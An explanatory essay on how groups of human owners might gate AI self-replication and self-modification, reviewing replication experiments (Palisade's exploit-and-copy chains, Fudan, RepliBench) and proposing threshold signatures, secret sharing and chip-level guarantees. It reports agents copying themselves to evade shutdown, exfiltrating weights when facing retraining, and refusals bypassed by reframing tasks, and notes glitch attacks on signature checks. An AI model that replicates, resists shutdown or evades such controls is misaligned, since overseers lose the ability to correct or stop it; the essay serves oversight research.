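# Can many human owners and maintainers keep control of whether an AI system copies or changes itself?

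## What does it mean for many people to hold the permission?

An AI system consists of files and programs, which computers routinely copy, so a capable system might copy or rewrite itself unless something prevents it. Researchers who worry about losing control of such systems want a human to give permission first. Today that human would mostly be somebody at the company that built the system. A group could hold the permission instead, so that a copy or change goes ahead only when enough members agree, much as some firms require two signatures on a large payment. The members might hold cryptographic keys, pieces of the model, votes, the right to review the software, or the machines on which the system runs.

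A small version of this exists as an art project. In 2014, Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar and artist in Paris, began work on the Plantoid, a welded metal sculpture of a plant. The sculpture is linked to a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. Visitors give the sculpture cryptocurrency, and when it has collected enough, the program pays someone to build another one.

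De Filippi described the procedure to Verbist (2017), in *Primavera De Filippi*. Once the money is raised, artists and programmers answer an open call with designs for the next Plantoid. The program cannot judge the designs, so donors vote by sending tiny Bitcoin payments to the address for the proposal they prefer. Each vote is weighted by how much the donor has given. The program then transfers the whole balance to the winners, who build the sculpture. By the time she spoke to Meier, in *When the Artwork Hires the Artist*, the voting rules had changed. Donors now receive a "digital seed", a token that can be resold, and whoever holds a seed can vote, so people who never donated can buy a vote on the next Plantoid.

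In both accounts, the voters choose which Plantoid comes next but not whether there will be one, because the call for proposals opens once the balance is high enough. A donor who objects can withhold their own money but can't stop others from donating. So a group can take part in a reproduction without having the power to refuse it, and this difference is easy to miss when someone calls a system community-controlled.

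### Copies, changes and the people around them

Replication here means that an AI system, or someone acting for it, sets up another working copy of the system, with its weights, software and instructions on a machine that runs them. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines an "AI system" more broadly, to include the training data and infrastructure such as compilers, the programs that translate code into something a chip can execute.

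A working copy needs both the weights and a machine to run them. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable disk but does nothing there. To run it, a machine has to hold the weights in fast memory and compute with them for every fragment of text it produces, and somebody has to supply and pay for that machine. Idle chips are also no use to a system that cannot move its weights onto them. The people in charge can therefore control copying at two points, the weights and the machines, and can lose control of one while keeping the other. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download (open weights), they permanently lose control of the file and can control only the machines.

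Self-modification means that a system changes its own weights, code or standing instructions, or builds a successor meant to replace it. The definition includes successors because a rule against self-modification would otherwise be trivial to get round. Suppose the owners forbid any edit to the weights of model A. Model A then writes the training code for model B, picks the data and runs the training, and B takes over A's job with A's tools and access. A's weights have not changed, but A designed the system that now does its job. An owner who cared about edits to A should care at least as much about B. Rewriting standing instructions takes much less work than building a successor, but a system that can do it may behave quite differently tomorrow with the same weights.

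An owner is a person or body with a formal right to approve or refuse a copy or change of the system, through a key, vote or share. A maintainer reviews and accepts changes to the software that the system consists of or depends on. A host provides a machine that runs all or part of the system. One person can hold all three roles, and an owner in this sense need not own the system as property. *plantoid*, by De Filippi, Bovill and colleagues, presents the sculpture as "a self-owned artist" that nobody can own as an object, but the sculpture's seed holders are owners in this sense because they vote on its reproduction. Whoever runs the computers that keep the blockchain is a host for the sculpture's program. De Filippi told Meier that she is the sculpture's "ultimate caretaker and maintainer", since the services around the blockchain keep going out of date and she has to repair things. The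 project depends on her more than on any voter, although she never gave herself a casting vote.

### Five ways to share it out

Each owner can hold a key, which is a secret number used to sign requests. The software that guards the weights or starts training runs checks the signatures and goes ahead only if enough of the named owners have signed, say three out of five (an approval threshold, or k-of-n rule). The owners never handle the model themselves, so their control depends on that software working correctly and on there being no other way to get at the weights or start a training run.

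The owners can also divide the model itself among themselves. Each keeps some of the weights on their own machine, nobody has all of them, and the owners have to compute together to get an answer. An owner who objects can withdraw their piece. This refusal doesn't depend on another program to enforce it, because the other owners don't have the missing weights. The approach is still unfinished, and Reuel and colleagues list "shared model governance" among the open problems of their field, in the same group as preventing model theft. They also warn that many of the tools they survey are hypothetical and speculative.

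Voting is the most familiar arrangement, and the art world has a second example in Botto, an AI artist that Mario Klingemann started in 2021. Botto generates images, and the members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose rules run as a program on a blockchain, vote every week on which ones to select. According to *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (2026), the voters see only the images that a "taste model" has already promoted into the pool, and the exact scoring is not always public. De Filippi explained to Meier that the votes also train the software that does the selecting, so that Botto can gradually make more of the aesthetic decisions itself. The members therefore influence how the system changes, but they do so by choosing between images, which is different from approving a change to the system. *Who Chooses the Artwork?* relies on Botto's own documentation, and a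 study of how people actually vote might show that the members have more control, or less.

In a token vote, each person's say is proportional to the tokens they hold. De Filippi, again speaking to Meier, objects that anyone with enough money can buy power over the outcome and hide it by using several pseudonyms. She credits Botto's team with programs that bring in people who cannot afford many tokens, but says these compensate for the problem without solving it.

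In code review, which software projects already use, someone proposes a change, a maintainer reads it, and it enters the official version only if the maintainer accepts it. This works well for the scaffold but badly for the weights, because a person can read two hundred altered lines of code but not a few billion altered numbers, and has to rely on tests of how the new model behaves. Review also does little to control replication, because someone can run another copy of the official version without submitting a change.

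Finally, each owner can have a complete copy. For example, ten universities might each run the same model on their own machines and decide what happens to their own copy. This differs in kind from the other four arrangements, although it looks like the most distributed and is often roughly what people mean by "decentralised AI". Keys, pieces, votes and reviews can all make one owner's wish depend on the consent of others, and a project that lets a single reviewer approve a change can tighten its rule to two. With separate copies there is no rule to tighten, because every owner already has everything needed to act. If nine universities refuse to let the model replicate and the tenth agrees, the model replicates, and the nine have no say over the new copy or any copies made from it.

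When each owner has a separate copy, one owner's approval is enough, so k stays at one however large n becomes. Adding an eleventh university therefore makes an approval easier to get, because one more person might say yes, whereas adding an owner to a three-of-five rule and raising the threshold to four makes it harder. Open weights are the extreme case, since everyone who downloads them becomes an owner and there is no list of who they are. Separate copies do protect the system's users against a bad owner, because no single owner can spoil or switch off all of them. As protection against the system itself, though, they are close to the opposite of a shared key, and this gives an easy argument to people who would rather leave the permission with a few central owners.

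### A red line without a named approver

The best-known demand for permission dates from March 2024, when scientists from China and the West met in Beijing on the 10th and 11th for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, among the participants. The participants agreed on a list of things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The first item in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that could replicate or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but not a successor slightly weaker than its maker.

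The signatories wrote "able to", so a system that could copy itself unaided breaks the rule even if it never tries. They also asked for both approval and assistance, so the system must need a person to do part of the work as well as agree to it. The Plantoid meets this standard rather well, because people vote on the design and other people weld it.

The signatories did not say whose approval counts. One engineer on a night shift, a customer who downloaded the weights and a stranger whom the system has paid are all humans. Another of the red lines concerns systems that consistently mislead "designers or regulators", and the statement calls for governments to register large training runs and for developers to prove that their systems will stay within the lines. This suggests that the signatories had in mind a company overseen by a state. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a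 Global Public Good* has developers make their case to "domestic authorities", which settles who checks the claim but not who may approve a copy or how many people must approve it.

Later rewordings of the line have left the same gap. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites the Beijing statement and gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of conduct to forbid. The phrase implies that someone can authorize replication, without specifying who. The example is also milder, because it only covers a system actually replicating, whereas the scientists in Beijing objected to a system being able to.

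Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but does not mention replication. Replication appears in the campaign's answers to common questions, where one example would prohibit systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the earlier wording, this example does not require human "assistance", and it allows small improvements without authorization. It still does not specify who must give that authorization. The organisers add that they do not endorse any specific red line, so it would be wrong to report this one as something the 300 signed.

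In 2026 the campaigns began to focus less on permission and more on limits. On 24 September AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued jointly with the two organisations that run the Global Call, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes this as "AI that can build itself". On 28 September, responding to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier models, Brakel (2026) demanded the same of the companies in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* goes furthest. Its signatories want no system designed so that it can self-replicate or "autonomously self-improve", and they make no exception for approval. Such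 a ban would remove the question of whose approval counts, at least for replication, because no group of owners could grant it. With any weaker limit, someone would still have to decide which humans count and how many must agree.

### Two tests

Any arrangement for sharing the permission must prevent whatever the owners have not approved, while still letting them act when they need to.

The first involves more than counting votes correctly. An arrangement with a flawless voting procedure can still fail if the system, or a helper, bypasses the procedure. The Plantoid's program controls money but not metal, so an artist with welding equipment and some savings could build an unapproved Plantoid. This doesn't matter much for a sculpture, but with an AI system the same gap would be a backup of the weights on a disk that the guard program does not cover.

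The second test covers urgent repairs, bad changes that someone has to undo, and copies that have to stop running. The Plantoid does poorly here. De Filippi told Meier that "it cannot die", and she designed it that way. *Gaka-chu* (2022), a paper on a robot arm that paints, warns that funding by donations can lead to long waits and deadlocks. Even De Filippi does not know who could sue if the winning artist takes the money and builds nothing.

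The two tests conflict. A rule that all five owners must sign is hard for a system to get around by persuasion, but it lets one owner on a long flight hold up a security fix. With separate copies, each university can repair its own model within the hour, but none can recall a copy that another has released.

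## How far can AI systems already copy or change themselves without permission?

An approval rule restrains an AI system only if the system cannot copy or change itself without its owners' signatures. If it can, raising the threshold from three owners to four adds no protection.

To complete a replication, an AI system has to get its own weights, gain access to a machine with enough fast memory, move a very large file there, install the supporting software, start the copy and keep it running. Failure at any step stops the replication, so researchers have tested the steps both separately and in sequence.

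### The steps one at a time

Black and colleagues built RepliBench (2025), a set of tests that covers four groups of skills: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up a copy on a new machine and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, which had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. But a model may not get ten tries if its first failure sets off an alarm, and the tests didn't require the model to do the tasks in a row. A system that succeeds at each of four independent steps 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time.

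*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five smaller tasks, from duplicating a program file to copying it into a neighbouring container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate machine. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The tasks involved copying program files rather than weights, and did not include obtaining computing power or money. The passes would matter more to owners than the overall score, which rewards speed and economy so heavily that Gemini 2.5 Pro came last after passing all five tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first after passing two.

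### Copying onto a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole sequence at Fudan University in Shanghai. They connected each of 32 models to the same simple scaffold, which let the model type commands and read the results, and told the system to replicate itself as a new running instance. The instruction included the address and passkey for a service that would allocate a second machine. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the system had to notice what was missing. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its scaffold were running in the new container and answered a tester's greeting.

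Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two best, built on Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each did so seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a decent home computer, did so three times.

All the models had open weights, which matters to owners because a closed model runs on its developer's servers. A copy of a closed model's scaffold would still send every query to those servers, so the developer could switch off the original and the copy together. With the open models, the system could read the folder containing the weights and get a second machine on request. Pan and colleagues therefore showed that few obstacles to self-copying remain once people have given up control of both the weights and the machines. They did not test whether a system could get past either control.

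### Breaking in and copying onward

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, also tested whether an agent could gain access to the target machine. The agent had to find a security flaw in a web application on that machine, use it to obtain login details, copy a model and its scaffold across, and start the copy. The researchers had deliberately built in easy flaws. The last two columns of the table give the share of runs that ended with a working copy. The first of these excludes runs in which the model refused the task, as Air and colleagues do, and the second includes them.

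| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
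| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability but not for predicting behaviour. But owners can't rely much on the refusals, because they were inconsistent, the researchers could often avoid them by describing the same task as a security exercise, and anyone who has a model's open weights can train the refusals away.

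The 81% for Opus 4.6 is for installing another model, Qwen3.5-122B, not for copying itself. The researchers had placed Qwen's weights on the starting machine because the weights of Claude and GPT models stay with their developers. None of these full-sequence experiments tested whether a closed model could take its own weights out of its developer's data centre, which is where the model's owners would put their lock. Air and colleagues warn that a capable system might get round the lock by recreating its abilities in a smaller model or using a substitute.

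Open weights are even harder to guard, because anyone can download them. In some runs, instead of copying the file from its own machine, the agent worked out that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, although nobody had suggested this.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, restarted it and pointed it at a new target with a different flaw. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, so the population shrinks if each copy gets fewer attempts than that before somebody shuts it down. The model refused in 327 of the 421 runs at the third step and succeeded in six, or about one run in 70.

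In a separate experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next. The researchers then ended the run. This shows that an unattended chain of copies is possible, but one run is too few to estimate how often one would succeed.

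The test conditions also favoured the agent. Each target had a single flaw and none of the usual defences, and stored its login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt named the target, and every target had chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable, though a system with money could rent one instead.

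### Able to copy, but inclined to?

Researchers asked the systems in these experiments to copy themselves, so the experiments measured capability, which is whether a system can replicate if it tries. They did not measure propensity, which is whether a system tries without being asked.

Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to testing agents' propensity to copy themselves in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Their agents ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and had instructions to keep the service available that did not mention copying. An automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service. An agent could start more instances in the same place, where the process would shut them down too, or escape by setting up a separate deployment.

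Of 21 model variants, 18 launched a new instance in at least one trial, but only seven ever escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in only 20% of trials but went past three instances in 80%, so it made copies much more reliably than it made useful ones.

The experiment shows that an ordinary instruction can lead an agent to copy itself as a means to an end. An owner who approved "keep the service running" might not have expected that. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the agents wish to survive, because a conscientious human administrator with the same instructions would have launched more instances too. The agents also stayed inside one cluster, where they already had the access they needed to create deployments. For the closed models, the new deployment cannot have contained the weights.

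Other evidence on how readily AI systems try to copy themselves is mixed. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system doing an unrelated task noticed that people planned to shut it down, then copied itself elsewhere. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. By contrast, Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no models try to replicate unprompted in its tests, although their measured ability to do so rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

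Models seem to copy themselves when something in the situation pushes them to, and there is no good evidence yet that they have a general inclination to do so. This is reassuring about the systems tested, but it doesn't justify weak safeguards, because owners will need the approval rule most if a later system is more inclined to copy itself.

### A review that stops in August 2025

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might help a system escape control. Three authors graded each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced a result that would carry over to real conditions.

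Uuk and colleagues took Pan and colleagues' experiment as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate themselves, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Under their grading rules the two cancel out, so the verdict is "speculative". This describes the state of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues add that neither study shows sustained replication without human help when systems face realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and evade detection.

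The review does not cover Palisade's May 2026 paper or list it in its references. The review's search covered studies only up to August 2025, and later ones were not graded. If the Palisade paper had received the same grades as Pan and colleagues' study, the count would have been two to one in favour, and the result under the review's rules would probably have been "weakly plausible".

The verdict looks shaky even on the two studies they did grade. Their scoring guide's example of insufficient coverage is testing replication "via isolated subtasks with no end-to-end integration". RepliBench fits that description, yet only one of the three raters marked its coverage insufficient. (The same rater gave Pan and colleagues the same mark.) If a second rater had agreed about RepliBench, it would have stopped counting as evidence against, and the verdict would have moved to "weakly plausible" without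 any new study.

The complaint about realism still holds, though, because Palisade's chain ran for three steps, against targets that the researchers had prepared. None of these studies has shown replication that sustains itself outside a test. The results may also be out of date, since Opus went from 6% to 81% on Palisade's test in nine months. The newest closed model tested is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and none of the studies covers the models that companies released in September.

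### Systems that rewrite their own scaffold

Self-modification has gone further than replication, mostly because people want it. The idea has an older theoretical form in the Gödel machine, a program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 and that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly any interesting change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a model and a scaffold, and keeps an archive of the agents that descend from it. It then repeats a loop:

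1. A search program picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes one feature that might help.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The search program tests the new agent on ten coding problems and gives it more if it does well.
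5. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the search program discards it.

After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software repositories, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. In a comparison run where the original, unmodified agent wrote all the changes, progress soon tapered off.

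Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify the scaffold but not the weights, so owners who guard only the weights would have missed the changes. When the researchers later put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best scaffold, it scored 59.5%, against 19% in the original scaffold.

People still chose the tests, supplied the model, wrote the search program and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with time limits. The agents could not change how parents were chosen or how the archive was maintained. The researchers monitored the changes and recorded each one, but no one had to approve a change before the loop continued.

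An approval rule could require owners to vote on each new agent between the fourth and fifth steps, before it enters the archive. That would have meant 80 votes in two weeks. Some would have been hard, because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored worse than its parent. Owners who approved only visible improvements would have rejected those two agents and ended the line before it produced the best one.

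Later systems give owners fewer points at which to vote on a change. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which Zhang and colleagues had not let their system edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem, so an owner has no finished new version to inspect before the change takes effect.

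An AI agent needs even fewer tools to change its own standing instructions. Liu and colleagues let agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment. OpenClaw keeps an agent's core instructions in a text file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. Some agents rewrote the file in response to what they read, and those running on the MiniMax-M2.1 model did so most. Agents that began with strict security instructions mostly left the file unchanged.

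The researchers then gave one of MiniMax's rewritten files to four models and tried 30 attacks on each, using web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Each model resisted between one and six more attacks than before. Liu and colleagues attribute this small improvement to the forum, where agents happened to be reading a lot about security that week. A different forum could presumably have made the agents less resistant. The agents stored what they had learned in notes, logs and code as well as in SOUL, so an owner who watched only SOUL would have missed some of the changes.

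### How much of its own development Claude does

The largest figures on self-modification come from a company describing its own work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into the main version of its software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure how closely people read that code, and careful reading gets harder as the volume grows.

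In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and no outsider has checked them. If they are roughly right, Claude plays a large part in building its successors, which counts here as self-modification when the new model replaces the old one.

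Claude has permission to do this work, so neither figure is evidence of a system evading its owners. People at Anthropic supervised the work, including the 26% that Claude led. But supervising work gives people less control than approving each change. Owners who wanted to approve every change would have to review changes as fast as the company makes them, and Claude already writes most of its code.

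## How does an approval threshold work?

Owners who want a say over each change need a form of approval that a machine can check and an AI system cannot forge. An email is not enough, because a capable system could write one in the owner's style. The standard tool is the digital signature, which already protects bank transfers and software updates.

### Signing a file

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), published by the US technical standards agency NIST for federal use, describes the method. Each owner has two related numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that anyone may know. The owner's software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, which is a short string of data. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that this owner signed this message. The public key doesn't help anyone produce signatures, so a device that only checks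 signatures holds no secret that an AI system could steal and use to sign messages.

Signing a very large file directly would be slow, so the software first computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size, including 140 gigabytes of model weights. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

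Suppose a developer has retrained a model and wants to replace the version that is running. The developer packs the new weights, scaffold and standing instructions into one file and sends it to five owners. Each owner runs whatever tests they think necessary, computes the file's hash and, if satisfied, signs the hash. The developer then sends the file and the signatures to the device that will run the model. The device computes the hash itself, counts the valid signatures and installs the file if there are enough. If someone changes the instructions after three owners have signed, the file no longer matches the hash they signed, and their signatures are invalid for the new file.

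The signatures protect only what is in the signed package. The OpenClaw agents that rewrote their own SOUL files could keep doing so under this scheme if the package did not include those files. If the package included them, an agent that learns by editing its instructions would need new signatures after every edit.

Signing a file doesn't control how many copies of it run. A perfect copy has the same hash as the original, so signatures that approve the original also approve the copy on every machine that accepts them, and whoever copies the file can copy the signatures too. Owners who want to control the number of copies have to sign a statement of where and until when the file may run, such as "this file may run on chip 4817 until 1 March", and the chip has to check its own number and the date.

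### Counting signatures on a chip

The device that counts approvals is the weak point if the AI system can reprogram it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the check into AI chips. They would seal each chip in an enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

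The guarantee processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only certain other chips could read them. It could also block a large training run until several states had approved it. An owner could use the encryption to guard against a system copying itself, and the approval requirement to guard against it training its own successor. Petrie and colleagues mainly have agreements between governments in mind, but they note that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules, so five universities could use the same mechanism. The processor is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that early versions might have to compromise on security.

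The guarantee processor takes its rules from its firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, so whoever can replace the firmware can replace the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short algorithm for deciding whether to accept a new version. The device stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. When an update arrives with some signatures attached, the device does the following:

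1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware.
2. It takes the first signature and looks up the signer, skipping the signature if that signer is not on the list.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted that signer.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using the signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
5. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted k signers. Otherwise it moves to the next signature, and it rejects the update if the signatures run out.

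Suppose a device requires approval from three of five owners. If an update arrives with two signatures from one owner, one from another and one from a stranger, the device counts two approvals and rejects the update. If it didn't count each owner only once, one owner could sign three times and approve the update alone.

The algorithm has no way to record a "no". Owners refuse by not signing, and the device can't tell an owner who objects from one who is asleep. To block an update, enough owners have to withhold their signatures that fewer than k remain, which takes n − k + 1 of them. Under a three-of-five rule that is three owners, since two refusals still leave three people to sign. (Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the number at n − k, which is one too few.)

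Counting extra signatures takes very little storage or computing time. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes a working version for packages of robot software. Going from one signature to three increased the signed wrapper around each package from 457 to 1,200 bytes, which is tiny compared with a file of model weights. It also made checking a batch of 1,000 packages 2.46 times slower.

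The same experiment provides less evidence about security. The researchers ran five kinds of attack, 1,000 times each, against one-of-one, two-of-three and three-of-three rules. The device detected every attempt in four of the attacks and 97.6% in the fifth, under all three rules. None of the five appears to involve a corrupt or hacked signer, which is the main threat a threshold is meant to protect against. For that case, *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* argues that an attacker would have to compromise k signers at once, but it doesn't measure how hard this would be.

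An attacker might also target the device instead of the signers. However many people sign, the chip makes a single yes-or-no decision. Petrie and Aarne describe a known attack on ordinary chips in which someone disturbs the voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that an invalid signature passes. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check or having several processors compare their answers. An attacker with a future quantum computer might also work out private keys from public ones and use them to forge signatures, so Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant methods. NIST announced the approval of three standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024.

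### Changing the rule itself

In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can change the list of signers, the number k or the logic of the check. Some changes of this kind must be possible, because people lose keys, leave their jobs and die. If the list could never change and three of five owners lost their keys over the years, nobody could update the device again.

But the same provision lets any three of the five owners sign an update that removes the other two from the list. They could also set k to one, which would let any single owner, or anyone who stole a single key, approve anything. The other two could not block either change, so a three-of-five rule protects the minority only until three owners agree to change it.

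Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different updates. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range. It makes sense to set the highest threshold for changes to the list and the thresholds themselves, because otherwise a smaller majority could remove the supermajority requirement.

Fixing some rules permanently would be safer in one way. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that limit future rules, but they think it would be difficult to express "no update may disadvantage a particular state" precisely enough for a chip to enforce. A "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to build. It suits a group that starts by forbidding almost everything and gradually allows more. It would be a poor choice for owners who expect to discover new dangers, because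 they could never tighten a permission that an AI system had learned to abuse.

### Splitting a secret

People sometimes use "k-of-n" for a different tool, secret sharing. Each owner holds a piece of a single secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, whereas with signatures each owner has a separate key and a device counts approvals. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

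A two-of-three version needs only a straight line. Let the secret be 7, and do the arithmetic modulo 11, which means that numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, like hours on an 11-hour clock. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. The three owners receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- The first owner gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- The second gets 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps round to 2.
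- The third gets 7 + 9 = 16, which wraps round to 5.

The secret is the value at x = 0. If the first two owners meet, they see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. The slope is therefore −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

With only their own share, the first owner knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 4 would fit with a slope of 6, and a secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 10. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, so the share doesn't narrow down the secret, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

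For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. Each further increase in the threshold adds the next power of x. Real systems use a secret far too large to guess and a correspondingly large prime number in place of 11. In a three-of-five scheme, if two owners lose their shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the secret but the thief cannot.

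A patient thief could steal one share this year and another next year. The owners can guard against this by refreshing their shares. In the example, they add the values of a line that passes through zero, such as 2x, so the first owner adds 2, the second 4 and the third 6. The new shares are 1, 6 and 0, and any two of them still give 7. But combining the first owner's old share, 10, with the second owner's new share, 6, gives 3 instead of 7. The refresh works only if the owners delete their old shares.

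### One permission or many

Secret sharing controls who can get the secret but not what they do with it. Suppose two of the three owners agree to decrypt a model so that a laboratory can run it for a week. Once they have assembled the key and decrypted the weights, the laboratory has an ordinary file. It can keep the file after the week is over, copy it or alter it without asking anyone, even though the owners meant to approve only one use.

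Some methods let owners decrypt a file jointly without ever assembling the key in one place. These protect the key for next time, but they still leave readable weights on somebody's machine.

A signature check in hardware can be repeated. The chip requires k signatures for each new version, and it can require them again when a permission expires. This works only if the weights are readable solely inside chips that perform the check, so the encryption in the proposal by Petrie and colleagues matters as much as counting the signatures. If a readable copy leaks, the signature scheme is no better than secret sharing.

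Secret sharing is still useful for files that nobody needs to run, such as a backup of the weights on a disk. If the owners encrypt the backup and divide the key among themselves, neither a thief who steals the disk nor an AI system that finds it on the network can use the backup. The owners can also combine the two tools, using secret sharing to protect the backup and signatures to control the running copies.

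### Permission that runs out

In the basic update algorithm, a device that receives no valid update keeps running its current version. This lets the device keep working while the owners are away, but it also lets the machine's operator keep the old version running by declining to install a stricter rule that the owners have signed.

Petrie and Aarne would deal with this through licences. Each chip would periodically need a new licence, which would set the oldest firmware version the chip may run. A chip with an expired licence or outdated firmware would stop. The operator could deliver licences by any route, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection, but it would need a reliable clock. If it measured time by counting its own cycles, an operator could leave it idle and save up permission for later.

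Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed requiring weekly approval to keep industrial AI hardware running, but only as a fallback. In the January essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) mostly favoured making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that proved too weak, he would fit the hardware with a chip that lets it keep running only if it gets three out of three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

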